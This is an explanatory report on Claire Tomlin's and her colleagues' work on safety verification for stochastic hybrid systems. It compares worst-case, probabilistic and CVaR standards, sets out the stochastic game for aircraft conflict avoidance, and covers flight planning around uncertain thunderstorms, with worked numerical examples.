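# Claire Tomlin on stochastic hybrid systems and risk-sensitive reachability

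## Three ways to judge safety when disturbances are random

Claire Tomlin is a control theorist at the University of California, Berkeley. Control theorists study how to make a system, such as an aircraft or a power plant, behave as required. According to her profile at CITRIS, a University of California technology institute, she chairs Berkeley's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences and designs tools for air traffic and uncrewed aircraft. She won a MacArthur fellowship in 2006. In 2017, the engineering society IEEE gave her an award for work on collision avoidance and the verification of avionics.

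Much of Tomlin's research concerns proofs that a system stays safe under every disturbance within stated bounds, but she has also co-written papers on random disturbances. *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control* (Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2013) computes the probability of staying safe against an adversary. A 2011 paper describes how to plan flights past storms whose positions are uncertain. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) and *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) address the severity of the worst outcomes. The definition of "safe" differs among these papers, and a design that passes one test can fail another.

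### Hybrid systems, policies and dynamic programming

The state of a hybrid system has a discrete part, the mode, and a continuous part. CITRIS's *Tomlin wins Macarthur 'genius grant'* gives the example of a power plant, where valves are open or closed while temperatures and pressures vary continuously. The aircraft that Ding and colleagues studied has three modes: flying straight, turning left and turning right. The mode sets the turning rate, and the position and heading change accordingly. In a stochastic hybrid system, the next mode and the next continuous state come from probability distributions that depend on the present state and the control. Wind, for example, makes the position after a turn uncertain.

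A policy is a rule that sets the control at each time based on the current state or the whole history. For example, "Turn right if the other aircraft is ahead and within eight miles, otherwise fly straight" is a policy. The safe region is the set of states where the system must stay. For two aircraft, it might contain every arrangement that keeps them more than five nautical miles apart. In a reach-avoid problem, the system must reach a target set within a fixed time without first leaving the safe region.

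Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backward in time. It computes the best achievable value at the last step, uses that to compute the value one step earlier, and continues to the first step. With 100 states, 10 steps and 3 possible controls, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ policies that use only the time and the present state, but the backward calculation needs only 3,000 evaluations, one for each combination of state, step and control.

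### Safety under every disturbance

Under the worst-case standard, the designer knows only that each disturbance lies in a given set, and the system must stay safe whichever disturbance occurs. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, solved this problem for systems that move in discrete steps. They argued that guaranteeing success requires treating Nature as an adversary who picks each disturbance after seeing the control.

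Their method starts with the states that are acceptable at the final time. It shrinks this set to the points from which no disturbance can push the system out of the original set. It then finds the states from which some control leads to one of those points, and discards any outside the safe region. The remaining states are the acceptable ones one step earlier, and the procedure is repeated back to the initial time.

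In an invented example, a vehicle must stay within 2 metres of a line. At each step the controller can shift it by up to 1 metre, and then a gust can push it up to 1.5 metres either way. With one step left, the vehicle must be within 0.5 metres of the line after the correction, so it can be up to 1.5 metres away beforehand. With two steps left, it must be exactly on the line after the correction, so it can be at most 1 metre away beforehand. With three steps left, no position guarantees safety, because the gusts cover a range of 3 metres and the acceptable band is now only 2 metres wide.

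Now suppose a full-strength gust has probability 0.01 per step in each direction, independently of earlier gusts, and the air is otherwise still. A vehicle that starts on the line and always steers back towards it leaves the safe region within three steps only if three gusts in a row blow the same way. This has probability 2 × 0.01³, or two in a million. By the worst-case standard, the vehicle still has no safe starting position.

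In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000) applied worst-case reasoning to systems with modes. In one example, two aircraft cruise until they come within a certain distance of each other. Each then turns 90 degrees to its right, flies a half circle and returns to its original course. The designer has to find the distance at which the aircraft can safely begin the manoeuvre, and the smallest turning radius that keeps them five nautical miles apart.

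In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) computed the states from which a pursuing aircraft could force a collision no matter how the other aircraft flew. They called this adversarial treatment of uncertainty "robust, if potentially pessimistic". They added that it may be too pessimistic for a quantity that is constant or changes slowly, because the calculation lets the adversary change it abruptly at any moment.

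### A limit on the probability of leaving the safe region

*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) requires a low probability of failure instead of guaranteed safety. The designer chooses a limit ε, say 0.01. The probabilistic safe set contains every starting state from which some policy keeps the probability of leaving the safe region at or below ε.

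To compute this set, they rewrote the probability as an average. Let 1(s) equal 1 if the state s is in the safe region and 0 if it is not, and multiply these indicators along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The product is 1 if the path stays in the safe region throughout, and a single exit makes it 0. The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

P(the system stays safe) = E[1(s₀) × 1(s₁) × … × 1(s_N)].

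A product of this kind allows a step-by-step calculation. Write V_k(s) for the highest probability of staying safe from step k onwards, starting in state s. Then

V_N(s) = 1(s), and V_k(s) = 1(s) × max over controls of E[V_{k+1}(next state)].

To illustrate the recursion with invented numbers, suppose an aircraft is close to another one. If it flies straight, it has a 0.9 chance of still being close but safe at the next step and a 0.1 chance of a conflict. If it turns, it has a 0.85 chance of getting clear for good and a 0.15 chance of a conflict. With one step left, it should fly straight, since 0.9 is higher than 0.85. With two steps left, it should turn, since flying straight twice gives a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of staying safe and turning gives 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The recursion gives both the policy and the probability of staying safe, and the best control depends on the time left.

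Abate and colleagues applied the method to a building where random noise disturbs the temperatures and only one room can be heated at a time. The mode is the room being heated, and the safe region is the desired temperature range.

In *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems*, Summers and Lygeros (2010) extended the approach to reach-avoid problems. Each possible arrival time has its own product of indicators, which equals 1 if the system first enters the target at that time and has stayed in the safe region until then. A first arrival can happen only once, so the sum of these products is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of this sum is again the probability of success, and dynamic programming applies as before.

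Exact answers are rare in practice. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, that a common remedy is to divide the continuous state into cells, but that the work then grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 cells per dimension, three dimensions need a million cells and six need a trillion. Worst-case calculations on a grid have the same problem. Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems of up to three dimensions interactively, and four or five were slow but feasible.

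### The average over the worst outcomes

The standard in the two Chapman papers uses Conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a random cost Z, such as the number of feet by which a pond overflows, the definition is

CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / α }.

The number t is a threshold. The formula takes the average excess above t, divides it by α, and adds t. The minimum occurs where t separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. At α = 1, the result is the ordinary mean. As α falls towards 0, the result rises towards the largest possible cost, ignoring outcomes of probability zero.

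The following example, also invented, compares three designs for a stormwater pond. Each can overflow in only one way.

| Design | Size of overflow | Probability of overflow | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 ft | 0.10 | 0.1 ft |
| B | 3 ft | 0.04 | 2.4 ft |
| C | 10 ft | 0.0001 | 0.02 ft |

For design A, the worst 5% of outcomes are all overflows of 0.1 ft. For B, they are the 4% with a 3 ft overflow and another 1% with none, so the average is (0.04 × 3 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 2.4 ft. For C, the average is 0.0001 × 10 / 0.05 = 0.02 ft.

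Chapman and colleagues note that CVaR equals the expected cost given that the cost is at least the threshold, provided that the distribution is continuous there. This common shortcut fails for design B, because its threshold is 0 and most of its probability is at exactly 0. Every outcome has a cost of at least 0, so the shortcut gives the overall mean of 0.12 ft.

From best to worst, the size of the worst overflow puts the designs in the order A, B, C. The probability of overflow reverses it to C, B, A. CVaR at α = 0.05 gives a third order: C, A, B. (A strict yes-or-no worst-case test would reject all three, since each of them can overflow.)

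The CVaR order also depends on α. At α = 0.01, A and C tie at 0.1 ft. For smaller α, A comes first, and below about 0.0003 the order is A, B, C, the same as the worst-case order. Someone has to judge how much of the tail matters, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

### The case for and against each standard

In 2019, Chapman and colleagues argued that worst-case methods can be too cautious to be useful, especially when the set of possible disturbances is large. They wrote that disturbances are rarely adversarial, since a typical storm passes without serious flooding and a typical vehicle is not being chased. The gusts in the vehicle example are not adversarial either.

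But their objection relies on a known probability distribution, which a worst-case analysis doesn't need. Bertsekas and Rhodes recommended their approach where a set of possible disturbances is easier to obtain than a distribution, or where a system must meet its tolerances with certainty. Chapman and colleagues accepted much of this in 2021, writing that worst-case assumptions are appropriate if probabilistic information is not available and the resulting cautious policy is still useful.

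Design C's ranking by CVaR depends on the assumed distribution. If the true probability of its overflow is 0.0001 per storm, a record of 1,000 independent storms has about a 90% chance of containing no overflow. If the true probability is 0.001, that chance is still about 37%, but the CVaR of C is 0.2 ft instead of 0.02 ft, and C ranks behind A. A worst-case analyst needs to know only that a 10 ft overflow is possible, but that figure also needs justification.

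Chapman and colleagues object to the probabilistic standard because "the probability of a harmful outcome need not indicate its severity". An indicator has the same value for an overflow of an inch as for one of 10 ft, which is why design A comes last on probability. In their 2019 paper, they write that the distance past the boundary may matter when the boundary itself is uncertain, or when mild violations are inevitable and only extreme ones have to be prevented. Ponds fit this description well. The objection is weaker where any violation is a disaster, as in a mid-air collision.

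A probability is also easier to explain. A town council can understand "a 99% chance of no overflow", but a CVaR figure requires choosing α and explaining what the figure means. The probability is easier to compute, too, because its recursion depends only on the current state. CVaR also depends on the history, because what has already happened partly determines whether an outcome ends up among the worst 5%. A policy that is optimal at the start may therefore stop being optimal partway through. Chapman and colleagues acknowledged that this takes extra effort and argued that safety-critical applications may justify it.

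## The probability of staying safe against an adversary

Engineers can fit a probability distribution to the wind, but they rarely have one for another pilot's intentions. Ding and colleagues' 2013 paper therefore combines the worst-case and probabilistic standards. It models the wind as random and the other pilot as an adversary, and uses dynamic programming to find the highest probability of success that the controller can guarantee. Tomlin is one of its six authors. An earlier version by the same six, Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues' *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games* (2011), states the main theorem without proof, and the 2013 paper proves it.

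### The game and the order of moves

A discrete-time stochastic hybrid game is a stochastic hybrid system with a second input, which the adversary controls. At each step, both players observe the mode and the continuous state. The controller chooses an action a, and the adversary sees a and chooses a reply d. The next mode and the next continuous state are then drawn at random from distributions that depend on the present state, a and d.

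Any fixed policy has a worst-case probability of success, which is what remains when the adversary replies as harmfully as possible. The max-min probability is the highest worst-case probability that any policy achieves:

max-min probability = max over policies of min over adversary strategies of P(success).

Kamgarpour and colleagues chose this order of moves to be "somewhat conservative", since the player who moves second has an advantage. Bertsekas and Rhodes gave Nature the same advantage in 1971. Worst-case theory in continuous time still gives it to the disturbance. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), for example, describes a game in which the disturbance may respond to the control signal.

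### The recursion and the theorem

Consider a reach-avoid problem with N steps. Let T(s) be 1 if the state s is in the target and 0 otherwise. Let W(s) be 1 if s is in the safe region but outside the target, and 0 otherwise. Then

V_N(s) = T(s), and V_k(s) = T(s) + W(s) × max over a of min over d of E[V_{k+1}(next state)].

The value is 1 in the target and 0 outside the safe region. Everywhere else, it is the highest average next-step value that the controller can guarantee. For a pure safety problem, the recursion is the same as the single-controller one in the previous section, but with a minimum over d before the average.

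The theorem requires both sets of actions to be compact, which for an interval means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. It also requires the probability of landing in any given set to vary continuously with a and d. Under these conditions, V_0 equals the max-min probability, and both players have optimal strategies that involve no randomisation.

The proof uses backward induction to show that no adversary can push the probability of success below V_0 if the controller takes the maximising action at every state and step. It also shows that no policy can raise the probability above V_0 if the adversary always makes the minimising reply. The conditions ensure that a best action and a worst reply exist, and that V_k is regular enough to be averaged at the next step.

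The continuity condition applies only to the actions, so the transition probabilities may jump when the state crosses a boundary. Finite sets of actions satisfy both conditions. A system with a continuous range of actions and no noise usually fails the continuity condition, because a tiny change in the action can move the next state into the target, making the probability of landing there jump from 0 to 1.

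### A worked example with two modes

Ding and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a single continuous variable v. In mode 1 its next value is 2v + a + d + noise, and in mode 2 it is v/2 + a + d + noise. The action a, the reply d and the noise all lie between −1 and 1, and the noise is uniform. The controller has to bring v into the target, from −1/4 to 1/4, while keeping it between −2 and 2.

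In mode 1 with one step left, the next value before the noise is m = 2v + a + d. The noise spreads the next value evenly over an interval of length 2 centred on m. If |m| ≤ 3/4, this interval contains the whole target, which has length 1/2, so the probability of success is 1/4. As |m| increases from 3/4 to 5/4, the interval covers less of the target and the probability is (5/4 − |m|)/2, which equals 1/8 at |m| = 1 and reaches 0 at |m| = 5/4.

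The adversary pushes m as far from zero as possible, adding 1 if 2v + a is positive and subtracting 1 if it is negative. The controller's best action is a = −2v, which makes 2v + a zero and is available if |v| is at most 1/2. The adversary's best reply then gives |m| = 1, so the guaranteed probability is 1/8 for every start with 1/4 < |v| ≤ 1/2. When |v| is above 1/2, the controller can't cancel 2v completely, and the guaranteed probability is 5/8 − |v| until it reaches 0 at |v| = 5/8.

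The paper doesn't compute the probability under other assumptions, but the same formula gives it. With no adversary (d = 0), the controller can keep |m| within 3/4 from any start with |v| ≤ 7/8, so the probability is 1/4. If the controller sees d before choosing a, the adversary's best choice is to push v outwards by 1. The controller cancels that push, leaving |m| = 2|v|. This is at most 3/4 when |v| ≤ 3/8, so the probability is again 1/4 for 1/4 < |v| ≤ 3/8.

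| Distance of v from 0 | Adversary moves second | Controller moves second | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

From 0.30, the adversary does harm only because it moves second. The order of moves doesn't matter from 0.60, because the controller has to push at full strength in the same direction whatever the adversary does.

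Mode 2 is easier because the state halves at each step and the controller can cancel v/2 anywhere in the safe region. The guaranteed probability of success in one step is 1/8 for all 1/4 < |v| ≤ 2. If the system stays in mode 2, a failed attempt leaves v inside the safe region, so the controller can try again. The recursion then gives 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/8 = 15/64 for two steps and 1 − (7/8)^N for N steps, or about 74% for ten.

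### Simultaneous moves

Suppose a controller and an adversary are flying two aircraft head-on. Each can swerve north or south, and they collide if both choose the same side. If the adversary sees the controller's choice first, it can match it, so the guaranteed probability of safety is 0. If they choose simultaneously, the controller can toss a coin and be safe half the time, whatever the adversary does. Simultaneous moves therefore require randomised strategies in general, because an adversary could match a predictable choice.

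Ding and colleagues acknowledged this. By letting the adversary move second, they obtained deterministic strategies, "albeit at the cost of conservativeness". How conservative the result is depends on the problem. Letting the adversary move second lowers the guaranteed probability of staying safe from 1/2 to 0 in the swerving example, but doesn't change it in mode 1 of the worked example. There, when |v| is between 1/4 and 1/2, an adversary who tosses a fair coin between d = 1 and d = −1, without seeing a, also holds the controller to 1/8.

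With a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions, the problem is not much harder to solve when both players move simultaneously. Each state and step has a small table of values, with one entry for each pair of actions, and linear programming finds the best randomised choice. If each aircraft has three possible turns, the table has nine entries. But a system that picks evasive turns at random may be hard to justify to pilots.

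Much of the later theory concerns games with no time limit, an extension that Ding and colleagues left for future work. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gives an example in which one player wants to run home and the other has a single snowball. The runner gets wet only by running just as the other player throws. A runner who runs with a small probability ε in each round gets home dry with probability at least 1 − ε. No strategy achieves probability 1, so for every strategy there is a better one.

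The usual algorithm for such games repeats the backward step until the values barely change, but the result can still be far from the true value. Grobelna and colleagues give the first valid stopping rule, after two published attempts turned out to be wrong. Their algorithm computes an upper bound on the value as well as the usual lower bound, and stops when the two are close.

Near-optimal strategies can involve probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space. Even so, *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) proved that if the value is clearly above or below a threshold, there exists a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the answer may still be hard, since nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm even for the simpler games in which the players take turns.

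These results are for finitely many states. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) gave the first implementable algorithms with convergence guarantees for continuous states and simultaneous moves. The method requires parts of the model to be piecewise constant, and it maximises a discounted sum of rewards instead of a probability. Yan, Santos and colleagues tested it on two vehicles competing for parking spaces.

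Another way to reduce caution is to limit how often the adversary acts. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) studies how much disturbance it takes to defeat a strategy that would otherwise win. A disturbance, such as a gust, can override the controller's decision at some steps but not others. This model suits wind better than a hostile pilot, who can interfere at every step.

### Two aircraft in a random wind

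The main application in the 2013 paper models two aircraft moving in two dimensions, one as the controller and the other as the adversary. The state has three continuous dimensions, which describe the adversary's position and heading relative to the controller. Both aircraft fly at 6 nautical miles a minute. At each 15-second step, each aircraft flies straight or turns left or right at one degree per second. A conflict occurs if they come within five nautical miles of each other during the next ten steps, or 2.5 minutes.

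The wind shifts the aircraft's relative position by a normally distributed amount at each step. The shift tends to be smaller when they are close together, because they then meet much the same wind. A second random term disturbs the heading.

Ding and colleagues solved the recursion on a grid of 121 × 81 × 73 points, or about 715,000, and plotted the set of starting states with a conflict probability of at least 1%. For aircraft flying at right angles, the policy they show is to fly straight while the other aircraft is far away and to turn as it nears the boundary of this set. A computer can do the calculation in advance from a wind forecast, so the aircraft only has to look up the manoeuvre in a table.

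The paper claims at least 99% confidence of avoiding a collision outside the plotted set. More precisely, if the first aircraft follows the computed policy, the two aircraft have at least a 99% probability of staying five miles apart for 2.5 minutes, whatever sequence of turns the second aircraft makes. The risk could be much lower with an ordinary pilot, who isn't trying to cause a conflict. A loss of separation, meaning the aircraft come within five miles of each other, is also far less serious than a collision.

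The figure depends heavily on the wind model, in which each step's disturbance is independent of earlier ones, given the state. But a wrong forecast tends to stay wrong for several minutes. Ten independent errors of similar size partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √10 ≈ 3.2 times a single error. If the same error persists for ten steps, the sum is 10 times that error. The real drift could therefore be about three times what the model predicts, even if the model is right about each individual step.

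One remedy is to require a guarantee that holds for every distribution in a set of plausible ones. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) develops this approach for safety and reach-avoid problems. The approach restores some of the caution of the worst-case standard, but applies it to the wind's distribution instead of to each gust.

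The model also checks separation only every 15 seconds. In that time, two aircraft flying in opposite directions on parallel tracks move 3 nautical miles relative to each other, so they could pass about 0.2 miles inside the five-mile limit undetected between checks. A slightly larger protected zone would fix this small error.

The number of aircraft is a more serious limitation. For busier airspace, Ding and colleagues suggest calculating the conflict probability for each pair and prioritizing the pairs above some threshold. But a turn that protects one pair can endanger another, and the 99% figure doesn't account for this risk. Tomlin has continued to work on this problem as a co-author of *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), which deals with safety constraints that conflict when there are many agents.

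### Grid errors and the number of dimensions

The aircraft grid has points a quarter of a mile and about five degrees apart. Between points, the true probability may differ from the computed one. Ding and colleagues had no proven bound on the difference, and they listed convergence of the grid values as an open problem for games, although earlier work had settled it for a single controller.

In *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems* (2021), Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues applied an existing error bound to the method. They used a model from the 2011 paper, in which a quadrotor helicopter has to stay above a moving ground vehicle. Random noise affects the quadrotor, and the adversary chooses the vehicle's acceleration. When the quadrotor has to stay within 0.7 metres of the vehicle along one axis for one minute, the bound on the error in the probability is 35,860. This bound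 is useless because a probability lies between 0 and 1. A grid fine enough for a useful bound would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ gigabytes of memory.

The controller itself may still be good. It never failed in 100,000 simulated runs, although the vehicle in those runs moved at random rather than as an adversary would.

Zhong and colleagues obtained a guarantee of at least 99.26% for the same task from one starting state, using about 7 gigabytes. They first proved that the real quadrotor can follow a simplified finite model to within 0.29 metres, whatever the vehicle does within its limits. They then tightened the 0.7-metre limit by that margin and solved the game on the finite model. This method avoids a general bound on the grid error but requires a new tracking proof for each system.

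The other difficulty is the number of dimensions. Ding and colleagues put the practical limit of the grid method at about four continuous dimensions, and adding a third aircraft would take the problem from three dimensions to six.

The 2011 study got around this by splitting its four-dimensional problem into two halves, one for each horizontal axis. Along one axis, it found starting states from which the quadrotor reaches the hover region within one second with probability at least 80%. The probability of succeeding along both axes, as the quadrotor must, can be lower. If each axis independently has an 80% chance, the chance that both succeed is 64%, and the quadrotor must also be inside both ranges at the same moment.

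### Methods for more dimensions

More efficient grids help to some extent. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, group cells into clusters, fix the probability of moving to each cluster, and leave open which cell within the cluster the system enters. The calculation assumes the worst cell, which treats the grid error as an adversary and gives a valid lower bound for the original system. Their method gives tighter bounds with less computation than earlier ones, but it still divides the state space into cells.

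Lavaei and colleagues describe barrier certificates, which are functions that bound the probability of reaching the unsafe set and need no grid. A common version uses a non-negative function B that is at least 1 throughout the unsafe set. Suppose some policy keeps the average increase in B to at most c per step, however the adversary replies. Then the probability of entering the unsafe set within N steps is at most B(s₀) + cN, where s₀ is the starting state. With B(s₀) = 0.004, c = 0.0005 and ten steps, the bound is 0.9%.

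B is hard to find. A poor choice gives a correct bound that is too weak to use, and failing to find a good one doesn't show that the system is unsafe. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends the idea to reach-avoid problems with polynomial dynamics. Each certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of success, and the method searches for the certificate with the highest bound. The method assumes a single controller and no adversary.

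For the largest systems so far, researchers approximate the value function with neural networks. Tomlin and Somil Bansal published DeepReach, an early deep learning method for high-dimensional reachability, in 2021. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) solved benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions, and their controller avoided collisions on a physical model car. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes controllers trained against a learned adversary that keep a 36-dimensional four-legged robot upright while people pull hard on it.

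These are worst-case methods, so they don't give the probability Ding and colleagues wanted. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) does learn probabilities by repeatedly adjusting a state's estimate to agree with the estimates for the states that follow it.

Learned values are hard to check in high dimensions, where they are most needed. *Solving nonconvex Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration* (2025) uses neural networks to solve games that have both an adversary and random noise. In two dimensions, the paper compares the result with a reference solution. Its high-dimensional test had no reference solution, so it reports only that the learned function had the expected symmetry.

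## Planning a flight around storms whose positions are uncertain

When two aircraft must stay five nautical miles apart, the region to avoid is known exactly even if the wind is random, but nobody knows exactly where a thunderstorm will be in twenty minutes. In *A Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem with Random Obstacles* (2011), Summers, Kamgarpour, Lygeros and Tomlin therefore treated the no-fly region as random. They computed the highest probability of reaching a waypoint within a fixed time without first flying into the storm.

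### From a rain map to an ellipse

An earlier paper, *Trajectory Generation for Aircraft Subject to Dynamic Weather Uncertainty* (Kamgarpour, Dadok and Tomlin, 2010), planned from the forecast alone. The forecasting system divides the United States into 1 km squares and issues new forecasts for the next two hours every five minutes. It grades the water in the air above each square on a six-level scale, and aircraft should stay out of level 3 and above. The planner groups adjacent no-fly squares into storms and draws the smallest ellipse around each one. The ellipse covers some clear air too, but the planner can check with a single inequality whether a point lies inside it.

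They tried this on storms near the Gulf coast of Florida on 7 January 2009, with two aircraft flying at about 7.1 km per minute. When the planner left out the storms' movement, the second aircraft's path crossed the later forecast position of one of them. When it included the movement, both paths avoided every forecast storm. But the largest storm didn't develop as forecast, and the first aircraft's path briefly entered the real no-fly zone. A small detour would have avoided the zone, but the planner didn't add one because it treated the forecast as exact.

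### The covering function

In the 2011 method, the ellipse has a random centre and angle. The covering function p_k(s) is the probability that the ellipse at step k contains the aircraft's position in state s.

Suppose a storm on a line covers everything within 5 km of its centre, which is equally likely to be at −4, 0 or 4 km. The storm covers the point at 3 km in two of the three cases, so the covering function there is 2/3. At 7 km it is 1/3, and beyond 9 km it is 0. For a random ellipse in the plane, a computer can estimate the covering function by drawing thousands of ellipses and calculating the fraction that contain each point.

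With a fixed no-fly region, the reach-avoid recursion multiplies the next-step value by an indicator that is 0 in the forbidden region. With a random one, it multiplies by the probability that the storm is elsewhere:

V_N(s) = T(s), and V_k(s) = T(s) + W(s) × (1 − p_k(s)) × max over controls of E[V_{k+1}(next state)].

As before, T(s) is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. W(s) is 1 outside the target but within the fixed limits of the airspace, and 0 otherwise. If the best average next-step value is 0.95 and the storm has a 10% chance of covering the current position, the value there is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

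This replacement is exact only under two conditions. A flight succeeds if the aircraft avoids the storm at every step before reaching the target. The probability of success is the product of the factors 1 − p_k only if the storm's positions at different steps are independent. The policy must also ignore the observed storm, since otherwise the aircraft's path would depend on where the storm had been. The replacement reduces the state to three dimensions, the aircraft's two coordinates and its heading.

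In the journal version, *Stochastic system controller synthesis for reachability specifications encoded by random sets*, Summers, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013) made the target random as well. They also used special structure in the random sets to handle more dimensions.

### A policy that reacts to the storm

In the second case of the 2011 paper, the storm moves as a Markov process, so the distribution of its next position depends only on its present one. The policy can use the storm's observed position, as a pilot with weather radar can. Because the present position is known, the recursion uses the 0-or-1 indicator again, and the randomness comes from the storm's next move.

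An aircraft can be much more likely to avoid a storm if it reacts to the storm's movement. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drift left or right, and the aircraft has one route on each side. A route chosen in advance will be clear half the time, but an aircraft that can wait to see which way the storm drifts can always take the clear route.

The full problem has six dimensions, three for the aircraft and three for the centre and angle of the ellipse, which is too many for a practical grid. The 2011 paper cuts them to three by fixing the ellipse and using the aircraft's heading and its position relative to the storm. This reduction is exact only if the target can also be described relative to the storm, because relative position doesn't determine where the aircraft is on the map.

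The paper applies both cases to the Florida data, with a 30-minute horizon, an 8 km protected zone and the same speed of 7.1 km per minute. The success probabilities are 93.3% and 83.08%, which can't be compared because the two cases have different starts and goals. On the same task with the same storm model, the best policy that reacts to the storm is always at least as good as the best one that ignores it, because the reacting policies include those that ignore the observations.

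### How much the independence assumption matters

Errors in a storm forecast tend to persist, like the wind errors in the previous section. In an example invented for this report, an aircraft spends ten minutes in places where the covering function is 10%. If the errors are independent from minute to minute, the aircraft avoids the storm with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the same error persists throughout, the storm is on the route either all the time or never, and the probability of avoiding it is 90%.

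The answer assuming independence also depends on the time step. Checking the same flight every 30 seconds gives 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and checking every two minutes gives 59%, even though the storm hasn't changed.

An estimate that is too low can lead to the wrong route. Suppose a second route has one minute at 30% risk and is otherwise clear. The calculation correctly gives it a 70% chance of success and ranks it above the first route, which it puts at 35%. If errors persist, the first route actually has a 90% chance of success and is the safer choice.

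Uncertainty about a storm's timing can instead make the method overestimate safety, because a miss now makes a hit more likely later. Suppose a narrow storm is certain to cross an aircraft's holding area in one of the next ten minutes, with each minute equally likely, and to be gone by the next. The risk is again 10% in each minute, so treating the minutes as independent still gives a 35% chance of avoiding the storm. But an aircraft that stays in the area for all ten minutes is certain to be hit.

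### Storm statistics from Spanish forecasts

Maryam Kamgarpour continued this line of work with Manuel Soler and others, without Tomlin. In *On Maximizing Safety in Stochastic Aircraft Trajectory Planning with Uncertain Thunderstorm Development*, Hentzen, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2018) estimated the storm's randomness from 720 short-range forecasts that Spain's weather agency issued between 15 and 19 December 2016. Each forecast gives the present extent of every storm cell and predicts where its centre will be over the next hour. It doesn't predict the cell's future size or indicate the prediction's uncertainty.

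Hentzen and colleagues compared the predicted storm centres with the observed ones and fitted a logistic distribution to the errors, because it gives large errors a higher probability than a normal distribution does. They modelled the cells' growth and decay in the same way, with larger cells changing faster. They limited the statistical analysis to 40 minutes because few cells lasted longer.

To get the covering function, they group nearby storm cells that are moving in similar directions. They then simulate each group's future 100 or 500 times, draw an ellipse around the result each time, and count how many ellipses contain each point. They combine the groups as if they were independent. As they point out, this overstates the risk if a point inside one group is more likely to be inside another.

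They tested the method on two flights near Spain's eastern coast at 792 km/h, using the storms of 19 December. For each case, they simulated 10,000 flights with random disturbances and checked them against the storms that actually occurred.

| Flight | Time limit | Computed probability of success | Simulated flights that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (340 km) | 40 min | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 (455 km) | 40 min | 0.56 | 88% |
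| 2 (455 km) | 60 min | 1.00 | 95% |

Hentzen and colleagues attribute the gap in the second row to forecast storms that never appeared, and they regard it as extra caution. The independence assumption may also have lowered the 0.56, since the recursion multiplies in a new risk factor every two minutes. In the third row, though, the computed probability is the higher of the two, so the calculation doesn't always err toward caution. That row also relies on the part of the forecast for which they had found the data too sparse.

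They overstated their results in concluding that the simulations had proved the computed safety levels accurate. All the simulated flights met the same day's storms, and a single day can't show whether a 56% forecast was right. The storm statistics also came from a period that included that day. A proper test would compare computed probabilities with results over many stormy days.

Flight 2 also shows how a tight deadline affects the best reach-avoid policy. At that speed, the aircraft can cover only 528 km in 40 minutes, which leaves little room for a detour. The recursion counts arriving late as a failure, just like entering a storm, so the best policy takes the aircraft through areas where storms are forecast to get it there on time. This makes sense if the limit represents fuel, but not if it represents a timetable. With a 60-minute limit, the aircraft goes north of the storms and arrives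 only one minute later on average.

The method was too slow to use in flight. Computing the storm probabilities and the policy took about four and a half hours at the fine setting and about 25 minutes at the coarse one, while a new forecast arrived every ten minutes.

### Routes fixed in advance

One way to save time is to choose a single route rather than react to the storms. In *Optimal Aircraft Trajectory Planning in the Presence of Stochastic Convective Weather Cells* (2017), González-Arribas, Hentzen and colleagues compared the reach-avoid method with robust optimal control, which looks for one route that does well across many possible storm movements. Robust optimal control minimises flight time plus a penalty for exposure, the expected time inside the storm.

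On a problem similar to the Florida one, the robust route took 527 seconds to fly and the reach-avoid route took 540. Computing the robust route took about 40 seconds, while the reach-avoid method took 700 seconds on a coarse grid and eight hours on a grid with about eight times as many points. But the two methods have different objectives, and the paper gives no probability of success for the robust route, so the 13 seconds it saved may have come with extra risk.

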